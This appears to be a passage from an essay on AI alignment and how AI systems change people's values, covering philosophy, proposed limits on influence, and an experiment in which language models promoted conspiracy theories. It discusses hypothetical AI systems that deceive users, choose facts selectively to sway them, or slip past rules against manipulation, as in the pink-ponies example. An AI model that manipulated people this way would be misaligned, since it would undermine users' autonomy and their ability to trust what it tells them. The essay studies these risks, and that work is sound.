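Philosophers have studied the same problem in decisions that people make for themselves. L. A. Paul calls an experience personally transformative if it changes what you value, as becoming a parent often does. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew explains why such choices are hard. You normally choose by what you value, but your present values may favour staying childless while the values you would have as a parent favour having a child. Emigration is similar. Research by the psychologist Anat Bardi suggests that emigrants' values shift towards those of their new country.

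Pettigrew treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, with the present self deciding on behalf of them all. Future selves count because the decision affects them. Past selves may count if they made sacrifices that the present self benefits from. Perhaps the present self may give its own values a bit more weight, but Pettigrew does not think its duties to past and future selves fix the exact weights.

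The choice of weights can change the decision. Suppose someone is deciding whether to adopt a child. Their present self scores a childless life at 6 and parenthood at 4, but the parent they would become scores parenthood at 9. Not adopting scores 6 whatever the weights, because their values would stay the same. If the present self has weight w and the future parent has the rest, adopting scores 4w + 9(1 − w), which is more than 6 when w is below 0.6. Adopting therefore scores higher than not adopting at a weight of 0.55 but lower at 0.65, though both weights give the present self only a bit more than half.

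This approach is more dangerous when an AI system makes the choice. The system may be able to bring about many different future selves, and giving them any weight rewards it for producing ones that give high scores, as happened with Bob. A commenter on Byrnes's post describes, with low confidence, a proposal from the Alignment Research Center's theory team that might prevent this. The system would predict the future self that each possible action would produce, and would act only if those selves, taken together, approved. Suppose one of 1,000 possible advertisements would make Alice want a world full of paperclips. The self who had seen it would approve of showing it, but the other 999 would be horrified by its effect, so the system wouldn't show it. The commenter expects the scheme to fail with extremely intelligent systems, but thinks people could hand over to a trustworthy AI before systems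 reach that level. The scheme also needs about as full an influence model as anyone could build, because it has to predict what Alice would be like after every possible action.

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about changes in values that people work towards. Someone who finds opera dull may keep attending because they suspect it has a value they can't yet appreciate. Callard regards this as a rational way to acquire a value, even though the person can't yet fully grasp the reason for it. A value model that recorded only their boredom would leave out the change they are working towards, and an assistant that relied on that model and never updated it might cancel their opera tickets.

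*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. Whether a change is legitimate depends on how it comes about, not on which values result. One plausible test is whether the person directs the change and can slow it down or stop it. The opera-goer can stop buying tickets, but a cult member can't easily leave. Someone whose feed fills up with opera clips is in between, because they can close the app but never set out to like opera. Adoption doesn't fit the test well, because a parent can't stop halfway, yet a freely chosen adoption seems legitimate.

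The test also requires forecasting. To know whether Alice can still stop a change, her assistant has to predict whether she would still want to, because gradual influence could remove that wish before she thought of acting on it.

### Counsel and manipulation

Byrnes doubts that there is a principled way to distinguish counsel from manipulation. He thinks our ordinary distinction relies on a mistaken idea of free will, in which a person's will has no causes of its own. If someone lies to you about what a button does and you press it, the liar seems to be the real cause, because the action traces back to the liar's will and not to yours. But our desires also have causes, such as biology and circumstances, and the better a system can predict someone, the less sense it makes to say that any one desire is really theirs.

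We also tend to call influence "counsel" when we like it and "manipulation" when we don't. People who are good at influencing others usually describe it in flattering terms. Byrnes's example is the title *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. He fears that an AI system could gradually shift a society's norms towards its own goal while classifying every step as helpful counsel.

Byrnes considers several replacements for the ordinary distinction. One would count influence as counsel if it moved people towards what they would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions. However, reflection may have no single result, and someone who thought for ever might go mad. Another would have the system learn which interactions people themselves judge to be good, but Byrnes objects that the system could shift those judgements too.

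Some readers thought he had given up too soon. One described deception, without mentioning free will, as A telling H falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give H false beliefs, which H then acts on in a way that serves A. Another pointed out that consent can turn manipulation into therapy or life coaching. A third replied that some people consent to these and later feel manipulated, because consent is only a prediction about what the coach or therapist will do.

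Another commenter used a principle from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. If you learned that tomorrow you would think rain was 70 percent likely, you would normally adopt that figure today, since tomorrow you will know more. You wouldn't if you expected to be drunk or deceived by then. The commenter calls a change of opinion legitimate if you would defer to its result in advance. This definition explains why many people refuse heroin even though they predict they would enjoy it and want more. It leaves open what makes a process deserve deference, and the commenter expects the answer to be as complicated as human values.

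A model of Alice's values doesn't need a principled line between manipulation and acceptable influence. No principled line separates mild soup from salty soup either, but a model can learn which soups she finds salty. If Byrnes is right, nobody can write one definition of manipulation into a system and rely on it for everyone. His point about shifting judgements is harder to answer, because Alice's own judgements can shift too. If the assistant keeps relearning what she counts as manipulation, it can gradually teach her to tolerate more. The designers could freeze her answers from the first day, but she would then be stuck with them even after she had reconsidered and changed her mind.

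### Limits on how far a system may change someone

Max Harms's stopgap penalises any difference between a person's values and what they would have been if the system had done nothing, so it doesn't need to distinguish influences the person would accept from those they would reject. Harms admits that this would discourage a system even from discussing the history of philosophy. The rule can also call for influence. Harms would allow even an intense story about pigs if it offset some other pressure and so brought him closer to the values he would otherwise have had.

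Kanwal and Tran would allow some influence but limit the amount. Let π be the policy under consideration, π₀ a baseline policy and d a measure of distance. The gap at time t is

gap(t) = d(E[θ(t) | π], E[θ(t) | π₀]),

the distance between the preference states expected under the two policies. The gaps must add up to no more than a budget B, and no single gap may exceed a cap, δ_max. The baseline depends on the setting. It might be minimal intervention for some products and a human tutor for an educational one. Kanwal and Tran add that a baseline without intervention is unsuitable where people's existing course involves addiction or violence, because a system may then need to intervene.

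They intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but the formula limits the distance from the baseline, however long the person took to get there. Suppose θ is how salty Alice likes her soup, from 0 to 1, and the cap is 0.2. Her taste could then shift by 0.2 overnight, but not by 0.3 over ten years. A change also uses less of the budget the later it happens. A shift of 0.02 that lasts for 50 weeks uses 1 unit, and so does a shift of 0.1 that lasts for only the final ten weeks, although the second leaves her five times as far from the baseline.

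Comparing averages can also hide a system's influence. Suppose θ is now a person's politics, from −1 to 1, and the baseline policy leaves them at 0. If a system pushed them to −1 or 1 with equal probability, their expected position would still be 0, so the gap would be zero. A distance between the whole distributions would be greater than zero.

A budget also doesn't distinguish good influence from bad, since an hour of teaching might use as much of it as an hour of flattery. Kanwal and Tran therefore combine it with other limits. One requires that people not be too dissatisfied when they look back from their final preferences. By itself, this limit would have the same flaw as the final objective, but the budget restricts how far the system can change people to win their approval.

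Both Harms's penalty and the budget require a forecast of the person's values with and without the system's influence. Kanwal and Tran accept this, and their list of what researchers still have to build includes models that forecast how interaction shapes people's preferences. A designer who adopts either rule to protect people from influence therefore needs a model of how the system influences them.

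### Rules about what the system does

Alice could instead give her assistant rules about its methods. "Do not lie to me" restricts how the assistant influences her, whereas "do not make me care less about my health" restricts the outcome. Suppose a lie would earn the assistant's company 2 points but has a 1 percent chance of making Alice stop caring about her health, which she scores at −100. An assistant that weighs outcomes expects the lie to gain 2 points and lose 1, so it lies. It needs an influence model to estimate the 1 percent chance. An assistant that follows the rule against lying only has to know whether it believes what it is about to say.

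*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) reports an experiment that tested a rule of this kind. Researchers had several leading language models argue for or against conspiracy theories and allowed them to lie. The models could substantially raise people's belief as well as lower it, though large changes in belief were more common when the model argued against the theory. Telling a model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies. The instruction contained nothing about which people were susceptible or which arguments would work on them.

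In the same experiment, people whose model had promoted a conspiracy theory rated it as more informative and collaborative than did people whose model had argued against one, and they reported more trust in AI. A company that chose its chatbot's behaviour based on what users said afterwards, as under the final objective, might have preferred the version that misled them.

A rule about truth works better for conspiracy theories than for questions where both sides have plenty of facts, because anyone promoting a conspiracy theory soon runs short of true things to say. Suppose Alice has a 50 percent chance of giving up ham, and there are five relevant facts on each side. Each fact against ham multiplies the odds that she gives it up by 1.5, and each fact in favour of ham divides them by 1.5. If she hears all ten, her chance of giving up ham stays at 50 percent. If she hears only the five against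 ham, the odds become 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, and her chance rises to 88 percent. If she hears only the five in favour, it falls to 12 percent. An assistant that never lies could therefore move her chance as low as 12 percent or as high as 88 percent by choosing which facts to tell her. In the British experiments on political persuasion, much of the models' effect came from the number of factual claims they made, so selecting facts may be a powerful way to influence people in practice.

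Alice could ask for stricter rules, but most of them require the assistant to predict something about her:

| Alice's rule | What the assistant has to predict |
|---|---|
| Do not say anything you believe to be false | Nothing about Alice |
| Do not leave me with false beliefs | What she will believe after each message |
| Do not frighten me into a decision | How she will feel |
| Do not make me care less about my health | How her preferences will change |

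Whether the assistant has broken the second or third rule depends on Alice's reaction, even though both rules sound as though they are about method. Kanwal and Tran propose something close to the second rule. They would require that the expected error in the beliefs behind a person's preferences not increase, counting only factual errors, not moral disagreements. A system can follow such a rule by modelling how Alice's beliefs respond, without modelling how her preferences do. However, many of her preferences depend on her beliefs, so a model of how her beliefs respond would still be useful to a manipulator.

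A commenter on Byrnes's post lists four methods of manipulation: picking only some of the facts, overstating them, mixing in small falsehoods, and attaching a moral that doesn't follow. An inspector could often detect the last three by comparing the message with the evidence. To detect the first, the inspector must also know what the system left out and whether it mattered. A fact matters to Alice's decision if hearing it could change her mind, so following a rule to include everything that matters requires predicting her response. The designers could use a rougher standard, such as including whatever most people ask about before they give up meat. They would then need to predict only how people in general respond, and could do so once, without giving the assistant a model of Alice.

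Another rule would forbid the assistant from choosing facts for their effect on Alice's decision. An assistant could follow this rule without any influence model, for example by answering her questions in the order she asks them. An auditor could test compliance by changing Alice's apparent reactions and checking whether the assistant selected different facts. The selection might still be lopsided because the assistant's sources are, but the assistant would not be adapting it to her.

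Such a rule can easily fail if the system gains when the person makes a particular decision. Two commenters on Byrnes's post discussed an AI that wants a future full of pink ponies and is told not to manipulate its user by the user's own standards. One thought the user could rely on it to report doubtful cases, such as a habit of describing possible futures in ways that show off the ponies. The other expected it to find methods that the user wouldn't recognise as manipulation, or to steer the user away from asking. A system trained by trial and error could learn such methods without planning to. If its reward depends on what Alice decides, and the rule forbids only lies, training will favour whichever true statements have swayed people like her towards the rewarded decision, much as the polarising recommender learned which articles to show.

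Alice may also want exceptions. She might agree in advance to daily nagging about her diet, or ask the assistant never to raise the subject when she is hungry. She can set these rules without a forecast from the assistant because she already knows something about how she responds. But if she has never heard of a method of influence, someone else would have to know enough about how it works to warn her.
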